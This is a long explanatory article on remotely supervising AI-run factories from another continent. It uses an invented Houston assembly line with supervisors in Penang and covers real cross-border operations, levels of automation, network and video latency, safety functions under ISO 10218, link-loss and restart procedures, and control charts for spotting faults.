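# Supervising AI-run factories from another continent: reliability, oversight and the human role

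## What remote supervision of an AI-run factory is, and where it exists

In remote supervision of a factory, people at one site watch, diagnose and partly direct production at another. A factory is AI-run to the extent that machine-learning software does the inspection, scheduling or robot control that people or fixed programs used to do. A remote supervisor watches the automated production, responds to automated requests for help and can change or stop some of the production. Companies usually seat remote supervisors together in a remote operations centre, a room from which they monitor and partly control one or more plants.

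Remote supervision and factory AI are both in commercial use. A chipmaker and a gas producer have supervised plants across borders for about ten years, and electronics manufacturers use AI for inspection and are now adding it to scheduling and fault-finding. It is much harder to find a plant that combines the two, and harder still to find an assembly line that does so with supervisors on another continent.

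An invented factory line, called the example line, illustrates remote supervision and provides figures for calculation. It is in Houston, Texas, and makes small electronic units at 20 stations in a row. Robots assemble the units, cameras inspect them, and an AI program schedules the work. The line produces 310 units an hour, or one every 11.6 seconds. Each unit passes through every station, so the line performs 6,200 station operations an hour, any of which can go wrong. Its remote supervisors work in Penang, Malaysia, about 15,760 km away and 13 or 14 hours ahead, depending on the season.

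### The layers of an automated plant

An automated plant is a stack of systems that work at very different speeds, and AI has entered some of them and not others.

Controllers are the lowest level. A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a rugged industrial computer that reads its sensors, runs a short program and sets motors and valves accordingly, repeating this cycle many times a second. Each robot has its own controller, which turns a target position into currents for the motors in its joints. Controllers normally use no AI. They are also normally within a few metres of the machine, because the cycle is too fast to tolerate slow replies.

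NTT's *Manufacturing Industry's First* (2025) describes an attempt to increase that distance. The Japanese telecoms company and Toshiba put the PLC in the cloud, about 300 km from the equipment, and connected the two through a dedicated optical network. The test used a simulated plant in a research centre. The equipment ran in a 20-millisecond control cycle, fast enough for car production, and the same set-up carried images for AI inspection at four frames a second. NTT estimates that the cycle takes between 100 milliseconds and one second over an ordinary internet connection. The companies aim to sell the service from the 2027 financial year at the earliest.

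The result does not extend to another continent, because distance imposes a delay that no network can remove. Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200 km per millisecond, so a signal and its reply take at least 3 milliseconds between sites 300 km apart. That leaves most of a 20-millisecond cycle for computing. Between Houston and Penang, the round trip takes at least 158 milliseconds, or nearly eight cycles, even on a perfectly straight cable.

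Engineers keep a factory's safety circuits separate from its controllers and production software so that a software fault cannot disable them. If someone opens the guard door at station 7 of the example line, the robot behind it has to stop. A switch on the door signals a safety relay or a dedicated safety controller, which removes power from the motors. This kind of control is called a safety function, because its failure would raise the risk of injury. An emergency stop is another example. In the usual design, these circuits use neither AI nor a long-distance link.

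The next layer is the production-tracking system, known in the trade as a manufacturing execution system. It gives every unit or batch an identity, records which station handled it and with what result, and sends it on to the next step or puts it on hold. A batch on hold can wait some minutes for a person to look at the measurements and release it, so that person can be upstairs or in Malaysia. Much of the cross-border work that companies do today takes place in this layer.

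Inspection is the area of factory work where machine learning is most established. A camera photographs the part, a neural network trained on pictures of good and bad parts scores it, and the part passes or fails depending on which side of a threshold the score falls. NPR's *Made in America* (2026) shows such a system at Roper Corporation, a GE Appliances plant in rural Georgia. If a camera detects the wrong gasket on an oven, the system shuts down that part of the line and plays loud music. "If you hear AC/DC, you know to come running down here," the plant's director of manufacturing operations told NPR. The AI detects the fault and stops the line, but diagnosis and repair still depend on having people within earshot, which remote supervision does not assume.

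Such a network is hard to train in a good factory because there are few defects to learn from. The Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Pegatron therefore generates thousands of artificial defect images from its design files and past data. According to *Pegatron Scales Factory Operations With Visual AI Agents, and Digital Twins*, a page by NVIDIA, which supplies the software, this cut the time needed to deploy a new inspection model by 67%.

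Robot foundation models are newer. A conventional industrial robot repeats a path that an engineer taught it, and it needs the part to be in the same place every time. A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on many tasks, that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, so the robot can handle a part that is slightly out of place. The model's output still goes to an ordinary robot controller, which controls the joints at high speed. Digital Watch's *Humanoid robots set to power Foxconn's new Nvidia server plant in Houston* reports that Foxconn, the world's largest electronics manufacturer, plans to have humanoid robots build AI servers from early 2026 using one such model, NVIDIA's Isaac GR00T N. (This plant is real and shares only its city with the example line.) CNN Indonesia's *Disiarkan Live Streaming, Robot Humanoid Rakit 17 Ribu Tablet!* (2026) reports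 a six-day trial in China in which humanoids from the robot maker AgiBot worked on tablet production in a factory.

AI agents are at the top. They are language models connected to the plant's data and to other software, which they can query and instruct. In June 2026 NVIDIA announced a reference design for a "factory manager" agent, which reads machine signals, quality records and alerts and hands tasks to more specialised agents for inspection or transport. The Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Pegatron, Advantech and Wistron were the first to adopt it. Foxconn's version links hundreds of specialised agents and gives plant managers answers and action plans in ordinary language. The company projects an 80% improvement in the time needed to find a fault's root cause.

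That figure is a forecast, and the savings the announcement gives for Pegatron and Advantech are also projections. Advantech's agent already acts on its own in the company's factories, but its job is to manage the energy that ventilation and lighting use. NVIDIA does report results for inspection. It says an agent that Spingence is developing for Cooler Master, a maker of computer-cooling equipment, finds 99.6% of defects and has cut escapes, the defective units that pass inspection, by 78%. NVIDIA also reports at least one result for diagnosis. Kinsus, which makes the boards on which chips sit, built an agent that combines pictures of defects with production data, and NVIDIA says it analyses defects with nearly 95% accuracy, up from 76%.

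Calling a factory AI-run therefore means very little without specifying which layer AI runs. The AI's computing can happen in the plant or far from it, and that choice is separate from where the supervisors sit. NVIDIA tuned its factory-manager design for a deskside computer in the plant, whereas the inspection AI in the NTT test was 300 km from the product.

### Monitoring, advice, supervisory control and teleoperation

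People use "remote control" for at least four kinds of work, which differ in who or what makes the machine move.

Monitoring means watching a plant without changing anything in it. Pegatron's engineers do this through digital twins, which are computer models of plants kept up to date with data streamed from the real ones.

When remote experts only give advice, people on site still do the physical work. Air Liquide, the French industrial-gas company, gives its plant operators connected glasses that let them consult an expert elsewhere while they work on the equipment. The expert sees the problem and suggests a remedy, such as turning a valve, and the operator carries it out.

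Supervisory control means setting goals and limits for a machine that runs itself, and stepping in when needed. Staff at Air Liquide's centre in Kuala Lumpur, for example, adjust how much oxygen or nitrogen a plant in another country should produce, and the plant's own controllers run the pumps and compressors.

Teleoperation means directly controlling each movement of a distant machine. Tutor Intelligence, a robotics company in Massachusetts, started this way. Its chief executive recalled in Automated Warehouse's *Tutor Intelligence gets Series A to scale warehouse robot fleet* that the company's first pilot robot, at a perfume company in New Jersey, "was 0% autonomous". Tutor's current robots stack boxes on pallets under AI control. A robot goes into an error state when it has no learned response to a situation, and an on-call worker, whom the company calls a tutor, resolves the problem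 remotely. This is an intervention, which means any human action needed to correct, restart or take over an automated task. Engineers at Florida Atlantic University have patented a more general system, in which workers run production equipment through cameras, sensors and an online platform. Weber (2026), in *Human-Robot Collaboration Process Enables Remote Manufacturing*, presents it as a university development, not as something a factory has installed.

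The four arrangements differ in what happens when the connection is lost. If people abroad only monitor the plant, it keeps running, but they can no longer see it. If they advise a local operator, the operator carries on without their advice. Under supervisory control, the plant keeps working toward the last goals it received for as long as those goals still make sense. A teleoperated robot should stop.

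One person may do all four in a morning. The labels are mostly useful for interpreting companies' claims, because a company that says it "remotely controls" a factory on another continent may be doing anything from looking at charts to steering a robot arm.

### The plants that people supervise across borders

The clearest intercontinental case is GlobalFoundries, a US company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It has plants in New York State, Vermont, Germany and Singapore. The New York plant is about 14,600 km from Penang, nearly as far as Houston is, so this is the real case closest in geography to the example line.

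GlobalFoundries began in 2015 with a team in Bengaluru, India, that worked on process integration and the analysis of yield, the share of chips that come out good. In 2023 it opened a second hub in Penang and extended the work to manufacturing operations and process engineering. Engineers at the hubs now do four things for the distant plants:

- They qualify tools, which means confirming that a machine works within its specification before it handles real product.
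- They classify defects, sorting the flaws that inspection finds by type.
- They watch statistical process control, the charts that reveal when a measurement is drifting further than chance would explain.
- They make decisions about wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips.

The last of these is supervisory control, though more of the product than of the machine. The company sees the time difference as an asset because someone in India looks overnight at questions that come up in Singapore at the end of the day. GlobalFoundries' *Manufacturing hubs* describes the support as running around the clock for all the company's manufacturing sites.

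In August 2025, GlobalFoundries advertised for a "Remote Technician" in Penang, Malaysia, under the title *Associate Engineer, Manufacturing Operations*. Applicants needed a diploma, at least a year's experience in a chip plant or similar workplace, and the ability to work rotating 12-hour day and night shifts. The duties include balancing work in progress between machines, dealing with batches on hold, helping to define the rules by which software decides which batch goes next, and monitoring the automated delivery system. They also include cleaning the boxes that carry wafers and doing first-level maintenance, which are hard to imagine doing remotely. The company may have copied these from a description of the same job on the factory floor, so the advertisement is better evidence of what the role covers than of how much of it is done remotely.

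Free Malaysia Today's *GlobalFoundries to ‘remote control’ factories worldwide from new Penang facility* described a US$1 million "control tower" of 16,000 square feet, from which some 300 technicians and engineers would manage five factories. But GlobalFoundries (2023) counted administrative and support staff among the 300 in its own announcement, so the number who supervise production must be smaller.

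The wafers, the machines and the hands-on work stay in the plant. It is harder to say how much of the control is AI. Singapore Economic Development Board's *GlobalFoundries wins WEF honor for manufacturing excellence* credits the company with more than 60 "smart manufacturing" solutions since 2020, but the count combines AI with sensors and ordinary analytics. GlobalFoundries says the model has improved yield and cycle time, but gives no figures. It also says engineers make the wafer decisions, with AI among their tools. Chip plants are unusually well suited to remote supervision because much of the transport is already automatic and nearly every step produces a measurement, so supervisors can see much of what they need to know on a screen.

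Air Liquide comes closer to running plants remotely, though its plants are simpler. It opened its first remote operations centre in France, followed by one in Shanghai in September 2017 and one in Kuala Lumpur in January 2018. The Kuala Lumpur centre cost €20 million, and Air Liquide said it would remotely manage 18 production units in eight countries, matching the output of oxygen, nitrogen, argon and hydrogen to customers' needs, reducing energy use and predicting maintenance. The network has since grown to eight centres and 210 production units worldwide, an average of 26 units per centre, according to a company account in CIOReview (2025). The account describes "real-time control" through the centres but only "monitoring" of the 210 units, so the centres may be able to control fewer than 210.

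Operators remain at the plants for maintenance and inspection, and they wear the connected glasses. CIOReview describes AI as an "enabler" and a "companion" that helps staff make decisions. It forecasts demand and helps plan production, but people make the decisions and conventional controllers carry them out.

The case is strong evidence that a company can run industrial plants from another country for years, but weaker evidence that it can run assembly factories this way. Gas flows through pipes, and a gas plant makes the same few products every day, so it has no equivalent of a connector that arrives bent or a screw that a robot drops between two stations. The eight countries are also all in Southeast Asia and the Pacific, so the Kuala Lumpur centre is better evidence for supervision across borders than across the world.

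Of the cases here, Pegatron makes products most like the example line's, but it differs most in how much people abroad control. NVIDIA's *Pegatron Simulates and Optimizes Factory Operations with AI-Enabled Digital Twins* describes five virtual factories, for sites in Taiwan, India, Indonesia, China and Vietnam, which teams use to monitor operations remotely and look for bottlenecks by simulation. Engineers can query the virtual factories in ordinary language and replay past events. When the project was still a plan, NVIDIA reported that one aim was for engineers in different countries to work in the same virtual plant at the same time.

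The platform includes remote control, but NVIDIA gives no example of an engineer in one country operating a line in another. The later account mentions six virtual factories and is more about planning new plants than running existing ones. All five economies are in Asia.

Pegatron's AI acts mainly on the factory floor, next to workers, many of whom still assemble by hand. One agent monitors the assembly through cameras and alerts the worker immediately if, for example, a laptop is missing a screw. NVIDIA links this agent to a 67% fall in defect rates and a 7% fall in labour cost per line. Another agent adjusts the settings of glue-dispensing robots by itself as the room temperature or the thickness of the glue changes. This second agent does control a production process, but only one, and without any help from abroad.

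### Dark factories

A dark factory, or lights-out factory, runs with nobody, or almost nobody, on the floor. According to Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, the ambition dates from the 1980s, when computer-controlled machine tools seemed to make uninterrupted production possible, but high cost and poor sensors held it back for decades. The most talked-about examples are now in China. Dark factories are easy to confuse with remotely supervised ones because both have empty aisles.

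People's Daily Online's *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026) describes visits to two "dark factories". At ten at night, driverless vehicles at Shenyang Machine Tool carry parts to more than ten large machining centres, where robot arms clamp them in place. A workshop head said that one person used to manage one or two machine tools at most and that the automatic line had raised efficiency by 50%. The only AI that the article describes in any detail there monitors for fire and for people smoking, and has little to do with cutting metal.

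At the second site, an ore-processing plant of the Guanbaoshan mining company, employees control the whole production process from a remote operations centre 2 km away. The plant fits the idea of remote supervision in everything but distance, which matters a good deal because someone from the control room can reach a mill in a few minutes if it makes a strange noise.

How few people work in a factory and how far away its supervisors are vary independently. GlobalFoundries has staffed plants with supervisors on another continent, while Guanbaoshan has an almost empty plant with supervisors nearby. People's Daily Online reports that China has more than 56,000 "basic" smart factories, over 9,000 "advanced" ones, over 500 "excellent" ones and 15 at the top "flagship" level. These are grades of digitalisation, which a fully staffed factory can earn, so the totals don't show how many factories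 are nearly empty or supervised remotely.

The limits that Singh describes for dark factories are relevant to the example line. Unattended production works best where a cell makes one part for weeks on end. It is easily disrupted by a change in the product mix or a single fixture that drifts out of tolerance. Many so-called digital twins also show what the equipment is doing but can't send signals back to control it, so somebody in the building has to be awake to read the screen.

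Remote supervision partly solves that last problem. In winter, an 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. shift in Penang runs from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. in Houston, so the example line could have alert supervisors all night without a night shift. But a supervisor in Penang who has only a one-way twin can intervene only by telephone. Even with full supervisory control, a supervisor there can't do physical work such as re-seating a fixture.

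### The case nobody has reported

English-language searches in late 2026 found no AI-run assembly line that people supervise entirely from another continent. One may still exist, because the searches were limited and a manufacturer might well keep such a line quiet. However, companies in this field publicise much smaller steps.

The closest thing to a remotely supervised AI-run factory is a training site in Watertown, Massachusetts, where Tutor Intelligence has set up 100 two-armed robots that pick up objects such as sponges and bags of snacks. The company's own robot foundation model controls them. *Tutor Intelligence builds Data Factory to train robot AI* (Demaitre, 2026) reports that between 45 and 50 people in Mexico and the Philippines supervise and teleoperate the robots, alongside staff on site. Manufacturing Dive also mentions remote workers in the United States. Some of the supervisors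 are therefore on a different continent from the robots, as are the workers in Manila who already watch and correct shop robots. But the Watertown robots don't make products. They are there to generate training data, which comes from people correcting their errors. When reporters toured the site in April 2026, a few days after the robots had started work, most of them were failing at their tasks, which would be unacceptable on a production line.

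Tutor's palletising robots are used in factories. BetterBody Foods, which makes peanut butter powder and similar goods, has two in Utah and one in Massachusetts. They are set up as a remotely supervised AI-run factory would be, with AI on the robot and a human on call elsewhere, although Automated Warehouse gives no location for the people on call. But they aren't as tightly coupled to other machines as the stations on an assembly line are. A jammed palletiser leaves boxes waiting at the end of a conveyor, whereas if a robot jams at station 9 of the example line, the next unit is due in 11.6 seconds, the eleven stations after it run out of work, and the eight before it have to stop as soon as the space between stations fills up.

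## Deciding what is controlled from afar and what must stay on site

The same robot can need to be stopped within a tenth of a second and need a software update next month, so a manufacturer has to consider each decision separately, rather than the whole line at once, when choosing what people abroad will control.

A decision must be made on site if it has to take effect sooner than a remote supervisor can see the problem and respond. On the example line, a supervisor in Penang who is already watching the right camera needs at least just over half a second to respond. One who has to notice an alert, open a view and work out what has happened will probably take tens of seconds.

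The next consideration is how much harm a wrong decision could do. If it could injure someone, a local safety function should make the decision, even when there seems to be enough time to make it remotely. If the worst result is scrap or a few lost minutes, the manufacturer can choose between local and remote control by comparing their costs.

It also matters whether anyone can undo the decision, and until when. A decision about a unit can be reversed while the unit is on a holding shelf, but not once a customer has it. Slow decisions that would do little damage if wrong and are easy to reverse can go to Penang or to software. Slow decisions that could do serious damage and are hard to reverse can also go to Penang, but a person should make them, often with somebody in Houston checking the physical facts.

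Many urgent decisions become less urgent if the line can set the affected unit aside. When a camera inspection is inconclusive, the line has to act within 11.6 seconds, but it can divert the unit to a holding lane for a later decision.

### Scales of automation

Engineers have a standard vocabulary for how much of a decision to give a machine. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on underwater vehicles with mechanical arms, whose operators had to cope with delay and poor pictures much as a remote supervisor does. The report described ten levels, given here in the shorter form that later writers mostly use:

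1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
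10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function gets its own level of automation, because a single level can't describe a system that monitors a production line by itself but never acts on it. They advised designers to consider first how a given level affects the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. They accepted high levels for choosing and carrying out actions where a person has no time to respond, as in the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor.

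The scales work better as a checklist than as a theory. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to another researcher, agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A manufacturer can use "level 5" to specify what a button does, but not to predict how well a tired supervisor will use it.

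### Four decisions on the example line

Stopping a robot is the easiest of the four to place. The safety circuit on a guard door works at level 7, stopping the robot first and informing people afterwards. The supervisor in Penang should also have a stop button for production trouble, such as a robot that keeps dropping screws. Pressing it should not require permission, because a needless one-minute stop loses only about five units.

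Handling a doubtful unit takes two steps. The line diverts the unit at level 7, and the supervisor then approves or refuses its release at level 5, after the software shows the image, the score and a recommendation. The time the supervisor has to decide depends on the size of the holding lane and how often doubtful units arrive. If 1% of units are doubtful, about three an hour arrive, and a lane with ten spaces takes more than three hours to fill. At 5%, it fills in under 40 minutes. GlobalFoundries' engineers already make similar decisions about wafers in distant plants.

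A supervisor can restore an old process setting in seconds, but that doesn't correct the units made in the meantime. If a wrong screw torque goes unnoticed for half an hour, it affects 155 units. Small corrections within limits that engineers have tested can run at level 7, as Pegatron's glue-dispensing agent does, and larger ones should wait for approval at level 5. Level 6 saves the supervisor a lot of clicking but is a poor fit for remote supervision, because the software makes the change unless the supervisor vetoes it, and the supervisor can't do that when the link is down.

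Installing a new AI model is rarely urgent, but it has the widest effect, because a model shared by all 20 stations affects 6,200 operations an hour. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, assessed 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use, such as safety, real-time operation and integration with other equipment. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria. The scores may be harsh, because a language model helped with the grading and was conservative, but they are still a good reason not to install updates automatically. Software can collect the test results and suggest a decision, at level 4. A person then decides, and the plant keeps the old version ready to reload. The first cycles run at low speed while someone in Houston watches, because the arm may move in ways nobody has seen before.

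### How long a response from Penang takes

Light takes at least 158 milliseconds to travel from Houston to Penang and back, and in that time a gripper moving at 1 m/s travels 16 cm.

Real connections are slower because cables don't follow the straightest path and the equipment along the way takes time to forward each signal. Microsoft's published figures for June 2025 show a median round trip of 208 milliseconds between its data centres in the Malaysia West region and those in the South Central US region, in Texas. The delay will probably be longer for a factory on an ordinary internet connection than on Microsoft's own network.

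The supervisor also needs video, which adds delay. *TeleMultiStream* (Lv, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured between 60 and 94 milliseconds from camera to display over a wired local network. Encoding the video took about 9 to 12 milliseconds in the higher-resolution test, and other steps, such as capturing, queueing, decoding and displaying, took the rest. The supervisor then has to react, which typically takes a quarter of a second for someone who is expecting a signal and only has to press a button.

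| Delay included | Running total | Gripper travel at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Light in a straight fibre, there and back | 158 ms | 16 cm |
| Measured network in place of the ideal one | 208 ms | 21 cm |
| Camera, encoding and display | 268–302 ms | 27–30 cm |
| Human reaction | 518–552 ms | 52–55 cm |

The robot's own response adds to this delay. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) found that software filters that smooth a robot's motion can take under a millisecond to compute and still delay the movement by tens of milliseconds. Some filter settings added more than 200 milliseconds at particular motion frequencies.

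Poor equipment can add more delay than distance. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) reports a mean video delay of 450 milliseconds for a remotely operated android, although the network round trip averaged about 40 milliseconds. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026), the camera and the vehicle's actuators accounted for nearly 400 of about 500 milliseconds of delay. A network speed test would miss most of this delay, so whoever sets up the example line should film a clock in Houston and compare it with the picture in Penang.

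### What delay does to teleoperation

In teleoperation, the delay recurs with every correction. The operator moves the arm, sees about 0.3 seconds late that it has gone too far, and moves it back while watching another delayed image. Operators can avoid overshooting by making a small movement and waiting to see where the arm stops, which is steady but slow.

In the Maniformer simulation, people needed about 13 seconds to bring a robot's hand to a 2 cm target with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds added, and 62 seconds with 800. Reducing the total delay below about 100 milliseconds made little further difference, but no link between Houston and Penang can get that low. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports a higher threshold for driving a mobile robot, with the first significant loss of speed and accuracy between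 200 and 300 milliseconds. The delay on the example line is at or beyond that threshold too. An operator who takes 26 seconds to reach one target on that line holds up the next two units.

Operators can do careful work despite a delay. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), three operators used a robot to steer a guidewire, the thin wire that leads instruments through blood vessels. They reached the target in 53 of 54 attempts, and the one failure was a robot malfunction. The median one-way delay was as high as 392 milliseconds for commands and 522 for video in some conditions. But the median attempt took 92 to 126 seconds, depending on the condition, which is at least eight production cycles on the example line.

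Contact tasks are harder to control from afar. An operator pushing a connector into its socket wants to feel the resistance, so some systems measure the force at the gripper and reproduce it in a motorised handle. The force reading takes 104 milliseconds to reach Penang and the operator's response takes another 104 to return, so a gripper moving at 10 mm/s pushes about 2 mm too far even if the operator reacts instantly, which can be enough to bend a pin. The handle can also push the operator's hand back too late. The robot then follows the hand, and the two may start to oscillate.

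KI.FABRIK, a research project on factory automation in Munich, warns that delay can make precise tasks impossible. *Training Robots Remotely*, from MIRMI, the robotics institute involved in the project, mentions that remote teaching could be used for a factory on the other side of the world. It adds that delay and lost data cause the most trouble in tasks that depend on precise force feedback.

Experiments differ on how much delay is too much. In *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Systems with Enhanced Transparency* (2025), a force-feedback system stayed stable with a delay of 150 milliseconds. *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024) reports that a one-second round-trip delay did not reduce operators' success at fitting a peg into a hole, but a two-second delay cut it from 90% to 65%. These results are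 encouraging for an occasional rescue but are weaker evidence for production, where the next unit arrives every 11.6 seconds.

One remedy is to calculate the force at the operator's end. KI.FABRIK does this with a digital twin of the scene, so the operator feels resistance immediately, but that resistance is only as accurate as the twin. Another is to let the robot yield to contact by itself. In Maniformer's tests, an experienced operator using robots with this kind of force control succeeded in every attempt to open a door, wipe a whiteboard or carry a box, compared with 80% to 87% of attempts using robots that held rigidly to the commanded position. Force control also reduced peak forces by 55% to 71%.

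Supervisory control goes further and leaves the whole movement to the robot. Researchers at MIT were working on the idea in the late 1970s with an arm that could unscrew a nut on a single command. It turned the nut, pulled to test whether it had come free, and repeated the turn if it hadn't. On the example line, the supervisor would send "take a new connector and try again", and the robot would make the corrections using its own sensors. If the insertion needs 20 corrections, a teleoperator spends about six seconds waiting for pictures, while a remote supervisor waits only once. If the robot can't do the task, someone still has to steer it or walk over to it.

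An operator who switches between the two kinds of control can lose track of which one is in use. Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control*, argue that steering several arms directly splits a person's attention, and that the display should make clear whether the person is supervising, setting limits or moving the robot. Someone in Penang who thinks they are editing a plan when they are actually moving the arm won't see the mistake until a third of a second after the arm moves.

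### Safety functions and ISO 10218

Delay alone is reason enough to keep safety functions on site. Light curtains stop a machine when someone breaks a beam, and engineers usually position them on the assumption that people walk towards the machine at 1.6 m/s. If the signal from a light curtain at station 7 had to go to Penang and back, the person would get 33 cm further before the robot began to stop. If a supervisor had to see the person and press a button, the distance would be more than 80 cm.

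The link can also fail, and a safety function has to leave the machine safe when one of its parts breaks. If a safety function depended on the link, every dropout would have to stop the line, and production managers would soon want to relax that rule. Relaxing it would leave people in Houston working next to robots with no protection. The stop button in Penang is useful, but nobody should count it as an emergency stop.

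ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and part 2 covers the cell around it. The 2025 edition, which replaced the 2011 one, makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit and adds cybersecurity requirements for cases where an intrusion could make a robot unsafe.

The standard's most relevant principle for remote operation is a long-standing one, a single point of control. While a technician has the robot under local control with a handheld pendant, nobody elsewhere may start it or take control back. The standard has also long required an emergency stop at every control station that can start robot motion. This requirement is awkward for a console in Penang, because an emergency stop that relies on an intercontinental link can't be as dependable as one wired to the cell. A sensible design lets operators in Penang request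 a start, which a controller in Houston grants only if the local safety circuit is intact.

Under the usual machinery-safety rules, restarting takes two separate actions. First, someone deliberately resets the safety circuit from a place outside the danger zone with a good view of it. This reset must not set the robot moving, so a start command has to follow. Whether a camera image counts as a good view depends on the cell's risk assessment. The manufacturer should settle that with a safety assessor, clause by clause against the 2025 edition, before it designs any remote start. Until then, the cautious assumption is that a camera isn't enough.

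### When the link drops

Nobody can send instructions to Houston once the link has failed, so the plant has to store its response in advance. Usually the two ends exchange short messages at regular intervals, and the plant treats the link as lost when several in a row fail to arrive.

How old a command can be before it counts as stale depends on the kind of control. In laboratory experiments with a small robot arm, Zhang, Liu and Li (*TEAR*, 2026) treated any teleoperation command more than 500 milliseconds old as stale, and the arm then held its last goal. The same limit would cause pointless stops for a supervisor who sends a command every few minutes, so ten or twenty seconds may be reasonable in that case.

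The line can keep running during an outage if it is unlikely to need the supervisor. At an invented rate of one intervention per 1,000 station operations, the line would need 6.2 interventions an hour. A two-minute outage would then have about a 19% chance of including one, and an hour's outage would almost certainly include at least one. Continuing suits short outages, products the line has made for months, and plants where someone on site can clear an ordinary jam.

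Zhang and colleagues tested a system that switched control between a remote operator and an AI model on the robot as the link and the task changed. It succeeded nearly as often as full-time teleoperation, with the person in control only 20% to 27% of the time. The model's success rate on its own was 30 to 40 percentage points lower. Each method had ten trials on simple pick-and-place tasks, so the exact figures won't carry over to a factory. Still, a model that does well with occasional help may do much worse during a long outage.

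Finishing the unit makes sense when an interruption would spoil it, for instance while glue is setting or a circuit board is in a soldering oven. The example line stops within 11.6 seconds if each station only completes its current operation, but emptying all 20 stations takes nearly four minutes.

In a hold, the robot stays powered and keeps its position so that it can resume quickly. This suits teleoperation and brief dropouts. The last goal may be a bad position to hold, though, because an arm commanded to push a connector into place will keep pushing. It should back off to a clear position before holding.

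A full stop removes power from the motors. It is the right choice when a station's state is unknown, or when the plant was allowed to run only under remote supervision, as it might be in the first days of a new model. It takes the longest to recover from.

The plant can combine these. The example line might continue for two minutes, then finish the operations in progress and hold, and stop after half an hour. When the link returns, the controllers in Houston should discard any command that arrives late. A "try again" sent before the outage may refer to a unit that has since moved on, so the supervisor needs to check the line's current state before sending a new command.

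### Restarting from afar

A remote supervisor can stop a robot while knowing almost nothing about what is in the cell, because a stationary robot is nearly always safer than a moving one. Restarting it safely requires an accurate picture of everything in the cell. People are especially likely to be inside just after a stop, because they go in to clear jams, and someone crouching behind a fixture may not appear on any camera.

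Air Liquide's *Digital transformation* describes a centre near Lyon that manages 22 gas production units in France and can stop or restart a site remotely. This is good evidence that remote restart is workable for process plants within one country, but much weaker evidence for robot cells, where someone has to reach in among the moving parts to clear a jam.

Suppose the robot at station 9 on the example line pauses because it can't pick up a part. If the guard encloses the whole cell and has stayed shut, and the safety circuit has stayed unbroken, nobody can have gone in, so staff in Penang can tell the robot to try again. If someone has opened the guard or pressed an emergency stop, or the power has failed, a person in Houston has to go to the cell first.

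That person looks into the cell from every side and confirms that nobody is inside. Anyone who put a personal padlock on the power switch while working there has to remove it themselves. The person then checks that the cause of the stop is gone, that no tools or loose parts remain, and that the software's record matches what is in the cell. If the software lists the gripper as empty when the gripper is still holding a connector, the first movement may drive one part into another. Any unit caught in the station goes to the holding lane.

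The person in Houston waits until then to close the guard, reset the safety circuit at the cell and tell the supervisor in Penang that station 9 is clear. The supervisor repeats the station number, because it is easy to start the wrong one of 20 similar cells. The supervisor then requests a start at reduced speed while the person in Houston stays outside the guard, within reach of the emergency stop.

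## Monitoring the line and calling for human help

A supervisor in Penang learns about a fault only if a sensor in Houston registers it and software passes the warning on. At station 9 of the example line, for instance, a robot picks up small connectors and pushes them into sockets. A rubber pad on its gripper is wearing out, so each connector sits slightly crooked and takes more force to insert. The connectors all still go in for a while, until one jams.

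### Control charts

The earliest warning comes from a control chart, which plots a measurement over time against an upper and a lower limit. Engineers usually set the limits three standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings scatter) from the normal average. The physicist Walter Shewhart devised the method in the 1920s. GlobalFoundries' staff in Asia use such charts to watch plants on other continents.

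Suppose the connectors at station 9 normally need 40 newtons (N) of force, with a standard deviation of 2 N. The limits for single readings are then 34 and 46 N. Averages of five readings vary less because high and low readings partly cancel out. Their standard deviation is 2/√5, or about 0.9 N, which gives limits of 37.3 and 42.7 N.

The worn pad raises the average force to 42 N. On a chart of single readings, the first point outside the limits appears after an average of 44 connectors, or about eight and a half minutes of production. On a chart that plots averages of five connectors, it appears after a little over four minutes on average.

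Healthy processes also cross the limits occasionally. If the readings follow a bell curve, 0.27% of points fall outside by chance. With 62 averages an hour, each chart gives a false signal about every six hours, and 20 such charts give about three an hour. So a single point outside the limits is a reason to look at station 9, but not to stop it. The limits also describe the normal range of the process, which can be much narrower than the range the product tolerates, so a connector that needed 43 N may still be good.

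### Force and timing signals

Control charts reveal drift well, but detecting a jam requires a faster signal. The simplest is a fixed force limit in the robot's controller. If the force at station 9 passes 60 N, the arm backs off.

Software can also examine the whole shape of the force curve. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (Grambow, Fenner and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a recording and then tries to reconstruct it. The network was trained only on normal runs, so it reconstructs abnormal ones badly, and a large error raises the alarm. A factory therefore doesn't have to collect examples of failures first.

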